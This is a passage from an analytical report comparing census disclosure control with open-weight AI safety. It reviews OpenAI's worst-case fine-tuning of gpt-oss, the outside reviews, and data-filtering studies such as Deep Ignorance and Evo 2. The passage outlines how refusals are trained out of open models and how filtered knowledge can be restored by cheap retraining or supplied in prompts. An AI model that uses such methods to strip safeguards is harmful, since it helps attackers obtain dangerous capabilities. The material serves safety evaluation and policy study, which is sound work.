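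Florida Republicans also sued over the 2020 census, challenging the Bureau's use of differential privacy and its imputation of missing residents. According to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*, a federal court dismissed the case in February 2026 because the plaintiffs sued too late, and dismissed a new version in July because they lacked standing, the legal right to bring the claim. They appealed to the Supreme Court.

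The plaintiffs argued that a proper count would have given Florida another seat in the House of Representatives (Perry, 2026, *Federal court nixes challenge by Byron Donalds, GOP college groups*). Noise could not have kept Florida from gaining that seat, because the Bureau published the state totals without it. In its *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*, the Department of Justice treats the appeal as a dispute about imputation and asks the Supreme Court to uphold the dismissal. The government is therefore defending the 2020 census in court while banning one of that census's main methods from future use.

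### Who may overrule the agency?

Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) objects that the order took effect immediately, without public comment, and overrode the agencies' technical expertise. The center knows of no precedent. Senator Elizabeth Warren has questioned whether the department had enough technical evidence and consulted enough experts. The Census Bureau replies in part that the department developed the policy with the Bureau's "technical guidance". But the order contains no estimate of how much the ban would improve accuracy or how it would affect disclosure risk.

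There is a reasonable argument for letting an elected government decide how to balance privacy and accuracy. Abowd and Schmutte treated that balance as a choice that somebody has to make for the whole of society. Statisticians can estimate each option's effects, but their training does not entitle them to decide how much a more accurate count is worth. Outsiders have also overruled an agency's caution before, as a British tribunal did in the abortion statistics case.

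The tribunal, however, heard witnesses about particular tables and gave reasons for its decision. Lutnick's order covers thousands of tables with very different risks. It also decides a different question, because it prohibits a method without stating what level of risk is acceptable. A government that wanted more accuracy could have told the Bureau to accept a higher risk of disclosure, or to meet a stricter accuracy target, and left the Bureau to find the best method.

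The order rests on general powers to run the department. It also refers to a federal directive that requires each statistical agency to adopt its own policies on confidentiality and accuracy "as enabled by the head of the parent agency". Defenders of the order can point to the department head's role in that wording, but critics can reply that enabling an agency to set its policies is different from setting them for it.

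The Bureau's director must still judge whether each table is safe enough to publish, but now does so with the department's lawyers and cannot add noise to the tables. The Secretary's order leaves the confidentiality laws in force, so the Bureau will not be able to use the order as an excuse if a coarsened table exposes somebody in 2030.

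## OpenAI's worst-case test before releasing gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. It had trained both to refuse dangerous requests, but it knew anyone who downloaded the weights could train the refusals away. So before the release, its researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. This malicious fine-tuning test is the closest AI counterpart to the intruder test that ONS ran on its 2011 census tables.

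Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often a model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argued that refusal rates describe only the released version of a model, which a determined attacker will alter.

### Absolute and marginal danger

OpenAI judges dangerous capabilities under an internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, which covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it could give novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI found that the unaltered gpt-oss-120b was below High in all three areas. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two further questions:

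1. Could an attacker fine-tune the model to reach High in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity?
2. Would releasing the model significantly advance what open models can already do in biology?

The researchers did not try to increase the model's capacity for self-improvement, because they thought it was far from High and that a little more training would not change this.

A model could pass on one question and fail on the other. A fairly weak model might still be the most dangerous one that anyone can download, and a model above High might add little risk if an equally dangerous one were already available. OpenAI emphasized this marginal risk more than in its earlier releases, reasoning that it could not intervene after publishing the weights. That reasoning is debatable, since being unable to withdraw a model is also a reason to worry more about how dangerous it is in absolute terms.

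### The simulated attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, has good training software, can collect specialised data and can spend at least a million dollars on computing. They assumed that this attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The original training run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $4.2 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour, so the attacker may lack expertise more than money.

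The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing, which cut refusals to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities. They then further trained one version on biology and web browsing and another on hacking exercises, using the methods OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. They published only an outline of this work and kept the altered models private.

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three open models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. It did not fine-tune these models, so it probably underestimated how dangerous an attacker could make them. That made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, an error on the side of caution when deciding whether to release it.

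The main closed model in the comparison was OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged below High. If the altered gpt-oss did no better than o3, OpenAI could reasonably conclude that it was below High too.

### What the altered model could do

OpenAI compared the biology version with human experts on five tests:

| Biology test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions about the stages of a biological attack | 20% | Above |
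| Solving problems in virology experiments | 40% (average) | Above |
| Obscure practical knowledge | 63% (80th percentile) and 80% (consensus) | Between the two |
| Correcting errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median) | Below |
| Correcting errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

Part of the improvement came from removing refusals. The released model scored about zero on the questions about biological attacks because it refused to answer them. The altered version still did worse than experts at correcting laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had added training data to address this weakness.

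Wallace and colleagues found that the biology version beat o3 by one point on one of their four main tests and did worse on the other three. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On those tests, the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with web browsing.

Further training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. On professional-level challenges, the altered model scored three percentage points below o3. No model completed any of five simulated attacks on a computer network without help. Wallace and colleagues blamed general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches, more than a lack of security knowledge.

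An attacker can also let a model try repeatedly. The researchers estimated that the model would solve about 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either area. OpenAI also found that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored close to the altered gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might add a small amount of dangerous biological capability, so OpenAI knew it was accepting some residual risk. The later conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* concludes that the additional harm is limited, although the tests measured the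 model's capabilities and not the harm people would do with them.

OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's model, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss was generally better. Partway through the testing, Moonshot and Alibaba released models that OpenAI found competitive with the altered gpt-oss. If OpenAI had finished testing before those releases, the altered gpt-oss would have looked like a larger advance.

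### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine its method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR saw an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from tests of another model, o4-mini, that OpenAI had maliciously fine-tuned. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments after receiving the reviewers' advice, so it could still change the test in response.

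The company accepted suggestions only if they concerned drawing out more dangerous capability or adding tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and were feasible within 14 working days. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent:

| METR's urgent recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check the results of the test on published laboratory procedures | Corrected a version that had overestimated performance and reran all the models |
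| Train the model on data more like that test | Added procedures with deliberate errors |
| Show how scores change with more computing at the time of use | Published this for one biology evaluation |
| Define the attacker's skills, data and computing power | Described them in the paper |
| Separate refusals from failures of ability | Published results for versions trained not to refuse |
| Give clear criteria for High, and justify them | Explained why it used one test, but did not publish the criteria |

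METR counts five of these as done and the last as partly done. OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17 recommendations, but METR counts eight, probably because it left out the one OpenAI had only partly addressed.

OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from its reviewers and acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked urgent. It rejected a proposal to give the model several attempts in every test and keep the best one, because it expected little gain. It also declined to estimate how well someone could do by using an open model to fill in the answers a closed model refuses to give, saying that closed models rarely refused the harmless questions that made up most of the tests.

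The remaining urgent proposal was to drop the test on published laboratory procedures from the criteria for High, because it reflects real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that no other test provided the same information. o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests, so the case for rating o3 and similar models below High would have looked much weaker without this one. OpenAI strengthened that case by adding the test on unpublished procedures, which models could not have seen during training. Every model OpenAI tested on those procedures, including o3, scored below the experts' 36.4%.

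METR did not assess gpt-oss's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it. METR also did not consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. For example, a biology company might heavily retrain the model for legitimate research and publish the retrained version, which would give an attacker a better starting point.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's review before it was published. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison between the draft and final versions of the paper, though METR says the removal did not change its conclusions.

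### How it compares with the census test

| | 2011 census test | gpt-oss test |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 18 volunteers, almost all from ONS and few with relevant expertise | OpenAI researchers |
| Time | About three and a half hours each | Experiments over a period long enough for rival models to appear |
| Resources | Two laptops and up to £50 | OpenAI's training methods and a simulated budget of at least $1 million |
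| Success | Correctly naming the person behind a count | Reaching High, or significantly advancing open models |
| Evidence | The person's original census form | Scores on stand-in tests |
| Judge | ONS, under a standard agreed by the Registrars General | OpenAI, under its own criteria |

OpenAI's attackers were much stronger than ONS's volunteers. They knew the model well and probably had better methods than most outsiders, so their failure is better evidence of safety.

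But the testers worked for a company that wanted to release the model, and a failed attack helped it do so. ONS had a similar conflict of interest. The eye-drop trial described earlier had more separation, since one firm anonymised the report and another attacked it. OpenAI's outside reviewers partly made up for this by pushing for stronger attacks, but they only advised on the fine-tuning and did not run a competing attempt. OpenAI also relied mainly on one general approach, whereas the census test had 18 people trying whatever occurred to them, so it is harder to know what a different team would have achieved against OpenAI's model.

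OpenAI had to infer from test scores whether its model would help someone cause harm, because it had no equivalent of the census forms. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns that written or simulated tasks may not predict success in a real laboratory. Scores can also be too high if the model saw similar questions during training.

OpenAI's definition of High concerns help for novices, but most of the tests compare the model with experts. A model that is worse than a virologist at fixing an experiment might still be very useful to someone who has never done one. However, a novice who gets good written answers may still fail in the lab. Comparing novices who use the model with novices who use only other tools would give more direct evidence, though it would take much longer and be difficult to do safely.

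A single success can also do wider harm with a model than with a census table, because an attacker who makes a dangerous version of the model can give it to everyone else, while an intruder who finds Anna in the table has exposed only her. ONS could tolerate a success rate of 45% because its standard allowed some correct guesses, but no comparable rate would be acceptable for a model that really could help people make weapons.

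### A threshold that outsiders cannot check

OpenAI decided what counts as High, tested its own model against that level and judged the result. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, criticised the company for relying on an internal framework without external oversight. METR's complaint was narrower but harder to dismiss. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

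Outsiders can see that the model did worse than experts on two biology tests, but without that information they can't tell whether a better score on one of them would have stopped the release. ONS also kept some limits secret, because knowing them could help an intruder. It is less clear how knowing OpenAI's pass mark would help someone misuse gpt-oss. A developer might be tempted to train its model to score just below a published limit, but it could do the same with a secret limit it set itself.

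OpenAI answers that it considers test scores together with likely attackers and available safeguards, so no single number is decisive. This is reasonable when the question is as difficult as how much a model would help a novice. The census standard of "sufficient uncertainty" had no number either, but the Registrars General had to apply it to a public promise the government had made, whereas a company can revise its own policy. As a compromise, METR suggested that developers share concrete thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before each evaluation and update them regularly as tests change.

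Other companies use similar arrangements. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, for example, sets out levels of dangerous capability at which the company's developers must add safeguards. OpenAI at least published enough about its test for critics to see what it lacked.

### Attackers who come later

Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they might not have drawn out everything the model could do. Their training datasets were fairly small and didn't cover some skills, and they gave the model only basic tools. They also didn't restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had removed from the original training data. Someone with more data or better tools might draw out more capability.

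*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls for worst-case tests that cover a wider range of changes, such as combining models or training one model on another's outputs. It treats ordinary tests as a lower limit on what attackers can achieve. Bengio and colleagues add that attackers may study open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, a danger that OpenAI's biology and hacking scores would not measure.

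The best reply is that future attackers will have better models as well as better tools. Someone with a million dollars in December 2026 has little reason to spend it on gpt-oss when stronger open models are available. A census table does not become obsolete in this way, because a new attack on old data could still reveal facts about the people in it.

This is a good defence of releasing gpt-oss, but it depends on other developers having since released stronger models. If each developer justifies its release by pointing to the previous one, dangerous capability can increase without any single release seeming to matter much. Wallace and colleagues warned of this and recommended judging absolute risk as well as marginal risk. OpenAI's question about High was meant to prevent this gradual increase, which is another reason the unpublished criteria matter.

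### What later developers published

According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations.

The nearest later equivalent came from the American company Thinking Machines Lab in July 2026. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how the company assessed its Inkling models with internal tests, four outside organisations and a fine-tuning study designed to bring out their worst-case capabilities. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models. It also considered whether Inkling would make harmful capabilities easier to use, because a model can add to the danger without being the most capable.

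In November the company released its next model in stages. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) explains that customers could at first use and fine-tune the model only through the company's own service. The company planned to publish the weights a week later, once outside safety testing was complete. Until then, a bad test result could still stop the release of the weights, just as a bad result from ONS's intruders could have stopped the release of the census tables.

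Meta took a different approach with Muse Spark Open in October 2026. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model received extra safety training and met Meta's own thresholds for release. The announcement does not mention malicious fine-tuning, though Meta promised a full evaluation report. Meta had earlier found "acceptable levels of residual risks" for the original Muse Spark, according to the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. But that finding would not by itself justify publishing the weights, because it concerned a model running inside Meta's own service, where the company could monitor use and change the safeguards.

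It is unclear whether the developers of several other leading open models have done anything comparable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published safety policies, and Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral are not among them. The list is not recent, and a company can test its models without publishing a policy, but outsiders then have less information to judge by. A hacking test would be especially useful for Mistral's Large 4, because its best result in the independent rankings reported by Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, was on a cybersecurity test.

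Amazon has published a safety policy and applied it to some models. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reported a risk evaluation of a model that customers use through Amazon's servers. When Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo as an open-weight model on 1 December, it emphasised coding ability, speed and cost. The Nova evaluation could not replace a fine-tuning test of Ergo, because Ergo is a different model and users can alter it freely.

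### Where open models stand now

OpenAI's closed reference model, o3, is now well out of date. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated in September that open models were about four months behind closed ones. If that was still true in December, the best open models would roughly match closed models from August 2026, about 16 months newer than o3.

Amazon's comparison gives a more concrete idea of the change. It includes GPT-5.5, a much later OpenAI model, but not o3.

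| Model | Weights | Programming (DeepSWE) | Programming (Amazon's own test) | Scientific computing (Terminal-Bench Science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 77.9% | 58.6% | 35.7% |
| Ergo | Open | 74.2% | 65.4% | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 69.2% | 55.3% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 71.2% | 80.8% | 67.9% |

Both open models beat GPT-5.5 on all three tests. They also beat GPT-6 Astra on one programming test but are still far behind it in scientific computing. None of these tests measures hacking or the ability to help with a biological weapon, so they cannot show that an open model has reached High. But gpt-oss failed at hacking largely because it was poor at long, practical tasks, and the newest open models have improved most at those tasks. Its score of zero on the simulated network attacks is therefore no reason to expect the newer models to fail.

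The improvement also weakens the argument OpenAI used in 2025, that gpt-oss was generally no better than o3, which was below High. A developer whose open model is much better than o3 can't use that argument and has to measure the danger directly. Meanwhile, the marginal comparison has become easier to pass, because a new model can be far more capable than gpt-oss without being much better than the open models already available.

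Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach High, and that developers would then need protections that survive fine-tuning. OpenAI had already tried one such protection on gpt-oss by removing some hazardous material from its training data and roughly halving several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way.

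## Removing hazardous material before training: Deep Ignorance and Evo 2

OpenAI removed some hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data. This method, called data filtering, is the closest AI counterpart of suppression. It is meant to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model's weights from the start, so that fine-tuning has nothing to uncover.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* ranks control of the training data and audits with full access to the model as the two most important safeguards for open models. It notes that the developers who report filtering have not published their methods or shown how well they work. Casper and colleagues compare OpenAI's disappointing result for gpt-oss with more successful experiments and suggest that the effect of filtering depends heavily on how a developer builds the filter.

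### The Deep Ignorance filter

The most detailed public experiment is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). A team from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford University and the nonprofit AI laboratory EleutherAI trained language models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data to measure what the filter changed. As a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they used facts about viruses and laboratory methods that are related to biological weapons but would not be enough to make one.

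Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches every document for 6,178 scientific terms, which a language model had extracted from about 15,000 papers on the target subjects. A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data. About 92% of documents pass at this point.
2. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, scores each of the other documents. Those that score above a fixed limit are left out.

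The researchers also tried the first stage alone, which removed every document with two or more listed terms. This cut 8.4% of the main training data, about 35 million of 410 million documents. For the final phase of training, which used more scientific text, the first stage alone removed 9.4% of documents and the two stages together removed 5%.

Building the filter and running both of its stages throughout added only 0.83% to the computing needed to train a model. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

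O'Brien and colleagues tested the models in two ways. In one, the model chose among four answers. In the other, it rated each answer without seeing the others, which makes clever guessing harder. Random guessing would score 25% on both.

| Filter | Biothreat questions, multiple choice | Biothreat questions, answers rated separately | General tests (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
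| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with both stages in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The general tests covered school and university subjects, common sense and reading. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one, and their small gains probably don't mean that filtering improved them.

On the biothreat questions, the filtered models scored close to chance when they rated each answer separately. On multiple choice, they lost only about 40% to 50% of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. Some of the remaining lead may have come from test-taking skill. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original set of questions, though the researchers had already discarded 405 questions that three other models could answer without seeing the question.

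The unfiltered model was also rather weak. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model of similar size trained on far more data, scored 65% on the same multiple-choice questions. The experiment shows that filtering can keep hazardous knowledge out of a modest model, which is easier than keeping it out of a very capable one.

### Two kinds of error

A filter can remove harmless documents, which reduces utility, or miss hazardous ones, which leaves residual risk. In an invented corpus of one million documents, 1,000 are hazardous. A word list flags 98% of the hazardous documents (its recall) and 8% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). A second stage reviews the flagged documents and restores 90% of the harmless ones, but also 5% of the hazardous ones.

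| | Word list only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents removed | 980 | 931 |
| Hazardous documents left in | 20 | 69 |
| Harmless documents removed | 79,920 | 7,992 |
| Hazardous share of what the filter removed | 1.2% | 10.4% |

Only about one in 83 of the documents the word list removes is hazardous, because harmless documents are so much more common. The second stage keeps 71,928 harmless documents that would otherwise be removed, but it also lets through 49 more hazardous ones. So it is worth using if one extra hazardous document does less harm than losing about 1,470 harmless ones.

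A developer would struggle to make that comparison. The 20 remaining documents may be too few for a model to learn much from, or one of them may explain everything that matters, just as a single unprotected cell in the village table was enough to expose Anna.

Most false positives also come from neighbouring subjects. Suppose the invented corpus contains 50,000 ordinary papers on medicine and biology, and the word list wrongly flags 40,000 of them. The filter removes only 8% of the harmless documents overall, but 80% of the papers a medical researcher would want in the model's training data. ONS's automatic rules similarly remove the most detail about small minorities.

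O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. In their tests, the word list caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were on the target subjects. Even the two-stage filter removed a news report on oil prices during the pandemic and an encyclopedia article about a cancelled college basketball tournament.

Those tests used labelled documents, many of them scientific papers. The researchers did not measure the filter's accuracy on the training data itself, because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult. They inferred from the models' poor scores that the filter caught most of the target material, but nobody has a complete list of the hazardous documents among the 410 million in the corpus.

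A developer can reduce the damage to useful knowledge by removing passages instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Removing individual tokens made their models as bad at medicine as removing whole documents did, but did less harm to their knowledge of biology. They also found that small increases in labelling errors made a filter much less effective. A developer with a poor filter can compensate by setting it to remove far more, but this makes the model somewhat worse at everything else.

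*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) gives another reason to think that removing too much data can make a model worse. It studied filters that remove low-quality text and found that, with enough compute, a language model can perform best with no filter. If that also holds for hazard filters, losing the harmless documents they remove would make large models worse, even when small ones show no effect on standard tests.

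### Further training

O'Brien and colleagues then tested whether malicious fine-tuning, of the kind OpenAI had applied to gpt-oss, could restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subjects. Safeguards that the researchers added after training failed more than ten times sooner. Some of those safeguards also failed when the researchers trained the models on ordinary encyclopedia text, which had no such effect on the filtered models. This matters because most people who adapt an open model don't intend to make it dangerous.

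The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not very many in absolute terms, since someone able to run a hundred could easily run thousands. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing would cost less than $100. Good training material may be a bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues report that creating the questions and collections of papers for this kind of test cost more than $200,000. Really dangerous material should be harder to assemble. Filtering may therefore protect a model best when the removed information is scarce or restricted, because an attacker can retrain the model on information that is freely available.

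The researchers also tried something like noise infusion, adding documents containing false biology in the hope that the model would learn wrong answers. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and on several tests it raised the model's scores. They suspected that even false documents made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Supplying the missing information

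*Deep Ignorance* also reports that filtered models can still use facts they did not learn in training if the prompt supplies them, a gap that no amount of careful filtering would close. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant summary. With the summary, the filtered models did well too.

Adding a safeguard after training made the filtered models much worse at using such passages. This safeguard complemented the filter in ordinary use, but every combination of defences the researchers tried failed when they both retrained the model and supplied the information.

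O'Brien and colleagues argue that the gap may matter less than it seems, because someone who can find the right passage can read it without a model. This argument is fair for a single fact that is easy to look up, but weaker for a novice who needs help to understand a technical paper or combine several of them. OpenAI's High threshold was about help for novices. Many AI systems can also now search the web themselves, so the user may not have to find the passage.

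The gap could be an advantage for a model that runs on a company's own servers. The company could train the model without hazardous biology and connect it to a database of the missing material only when a vetted researcher is using it. A developer who publishes the weights gives up this control.

### The viruses missing from Evo 2

Evo 2 is a model of DNA that the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, developed with the chip company NVIDIA and several universities. It learned to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence by training on about 9 trillion letters from all domains of life. Biologists can use it to predict the effects of mutations or to design new sequences. According to the Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, it was the largest fully open biological AI model when it was first released in February 2025. *Nature* published the paper, *Genome modelling and design across all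 domains of life with Evo 2*, in 2026.

Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes, which are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, other animals, plants and fungi. A comparison published by NVIDIA shows that they kept viruses that infect bacteria. The exclusion rule is much simpler than a word list because sequence databases already record what kind of organism or virus each genome comes from.

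The developers tested the model on the kinds of virus they had excluded. ScienceBlog reports that it did no better than chance on some tasks. The team tried to make it produce proteins from dangerous viruses and described the results as "effectively random."

The exclusion also took the same abilities away from legitimate researchers. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, an article on governing such models, notes that it weakened predictions about human viruses. Scientists could use such predictions to track new variants or design vaccines. The exclusion also covers viruses of crops and farm animals, many of which pose no threat to people, so a measure meant to protect against human pandemics makes the model less useful to plant scientists.

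Later work, including *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), found that further training could restore some of the missing abilities. The exclusion therefore limits what Evo 2 can do as released, but not reliably what a skilled user could train it to do.

It is also unclear whether the developers removed the right data. Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that there was "no expert-backed guidance on which data poses meaningful risks", so some developers made their best guess. Evo 2's developers had to decide largely for themselves how much virology capability to withhold from other scientists, whereas a census office, which also has to judge which cells are unsafe, can draw on written standards and decades of practice.

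### Working out what the filter removed

Nobody knows exactly how much the filtering reduced Evo 2's abilities, because its developers did not train an otherwise identical model on data that included the removed viruses. Maiwald and colleagues made that comparison for models of proteins, the molecules that genes encode, by training models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins.

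In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect. A score of 1 means the ranking perfectly matches laboratory results, and 0 means it has no relation to them. The table shows how much the score improved between the smallest and largest models.

| Training data | Improvement on viral proteins | Improvement on other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.196 | 0.232 |
| Without viral proteins | 0.071 | 0.231 |

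The filter was very selective, since it barely reduced performance on other proteins. But the filtered models still improved 36% as much as the unfiltered models on viral proteins, although their training data included no proteins that the database labelled as viral. They must have learned something useful about viruses from the proteins of other organisms, some of which closely resemble viral ones.

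Removing every document that states a fact may not be enough, because the fact can sometimes be worked out from other documents. For example, a developer might remove every page that gives the train time from Ashford to Camley. If other pages say that Ashford to Burley takes 40 minutes and Burley to Camley another 25, the total of 65 minutes can still be worked out. Statisticians have the same problem when readers can use a table's totals to recover its suppressed cells.

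The census office can solve this problem by calculating which further cells to hide, but an AI developer has no such calculation for documents. It would have to know which harmless documents together imply a hazardous fact, and excluding them all could remove much of ordinary biology from the training data. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge in practice from data that has passed a filter. Rathi and Radford add that filters detect text about a subject, which may not be the text that teaches a model the most.

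Image generators seem to be especially good at filling such gaps. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that models trained only on images approved by a safety filter still produced unsafe ones. A stricter filter discarded another 14.7% of the approved images, but the share of unsafe outputs fell only from 16.6% to 13.6%. *No Safe Dose* argues that images the filter missed do not explain the remaining unsafe outputs. A generator can presumably combine individually harmless elements into an unsafe image.

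Scientific knowledge may be harder to reconstruct. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small part of the training data, but fails for general tendencies such as using abusive language. Bengio and colleagues find that it works better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Results from the protein models give some support to this view. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses from the training data, performance on other families changed little, which suggests that the models depended mainly on direct examples of each family.

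In the same study, a narrow filter achieved most of the effect of a much broader one. For models with 650 million parameters, removing only the proteins of viruses that infect humans took out 0.11% of the data and raised the prediction error on viral proteins by 0.102. Removing all viral proteins and their close relatives took out 4.8%, about 42 times as much, and raised the error by 0.161. The broad filter also removed proteins from viruses that pose no danger to people.

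However, that effect was uneven across viruses. In the largest model, one family accounted for about 78% of the lost ability to predict viral sequences. The average loss can be large even when protection is weak for particular viruses, just as average re-identification risk can be low even when one patient is exposed. At every model size, further training at modest cost restored nearly all of the lost performance.

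### Does filtering work better in larger models?

Rathi and Radford trained language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering had a greater effect on the larger ones. Their largest model, with medical tokens removed, was as bad at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing. Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend in proteins, and they report that *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) found it in language models with up to 5 billion parameters.

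The trend partly reflects faster improvement in the unfiltered models. In the protein study, the filtered models also got better at viral proteins as they grew, but more slowly. A larger gap shows that the filter is holding back more ability, but a larger filtered model can still be more capable than a smaller one. A release decision therefore still needs a test of absolute capability, like OpenAI's for gpt-oss.

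Studies disagree about whether the protection also lasts longer in larger models. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more retraining to recover, even as a share of their original training. Rathi and Radford found that this share fell as their language models grew, although filtering still held up better than a leading method for removing knowledge after training.

*DETER*, a November 2026 paper that also used medicine as a stand-in, gives a more worrying figure. Retraining its largest model, which has about 1 billion parameters, on about 100,000 tokens of medical text cancelled the effect of filtering. Actively training the model to do poorly at predicting medical text raised the number of tokens needed to about 2.1 million. O'Brien and colleagues' models had withstood up to 300 million tokens, but their tests measured answers to exam questions, while *DETER* measured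 how well the model predicted medical text. Quoting only one of these figures could make filtering look either very strong or nearly useless.

All these models are small by current standards. The largest, in *Deep Ignorance*, had about one seventeenth as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. They cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned some basic French from short quotations in English web pages. Larger models may also be better at inferring missing facts from the remaining data.

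Testing this at full scale would be expensive. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments with training data as costly, error-prone and slow to give results. A census office that finds an unsafe cell in a draft table can redo the table, but a developer may learn only at the end of a long training run that its filter missed something, and may then have to start again.

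*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* explores an alternative that avoids a second full training run. The developer trains the model so that knowledge of a sensitive subject collects in a part that can be removed later. The developer could then publish the model without that part and give vetted users the complete one.

Some developers do not yet filter for particular dangers. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the language model's developers removed sensitive personal information and sexual content from its training data but left detection "for individual harms" to future work.

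## Model weights that may reveal their training records

Weights can also reveal facts about people whose records a developer used in training, and the statistical agencies' methods apply almost directly to this risk. UK research facilities now attack trained models before releasing them, much as ONS's intruders attacked draft census tables. Google has published a language model trained with differential privacy, the method the US Census Bureau used to protect its 2020 census data.

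### What a model retains about one person

If a hospital fits a straight line to the ages and blood pressures of 5,000 patients, the model is two numbers, and each summarises all 5,000 people. A large language model has billions of weights. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) write in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* that a model of this size can retain details of individual training records.

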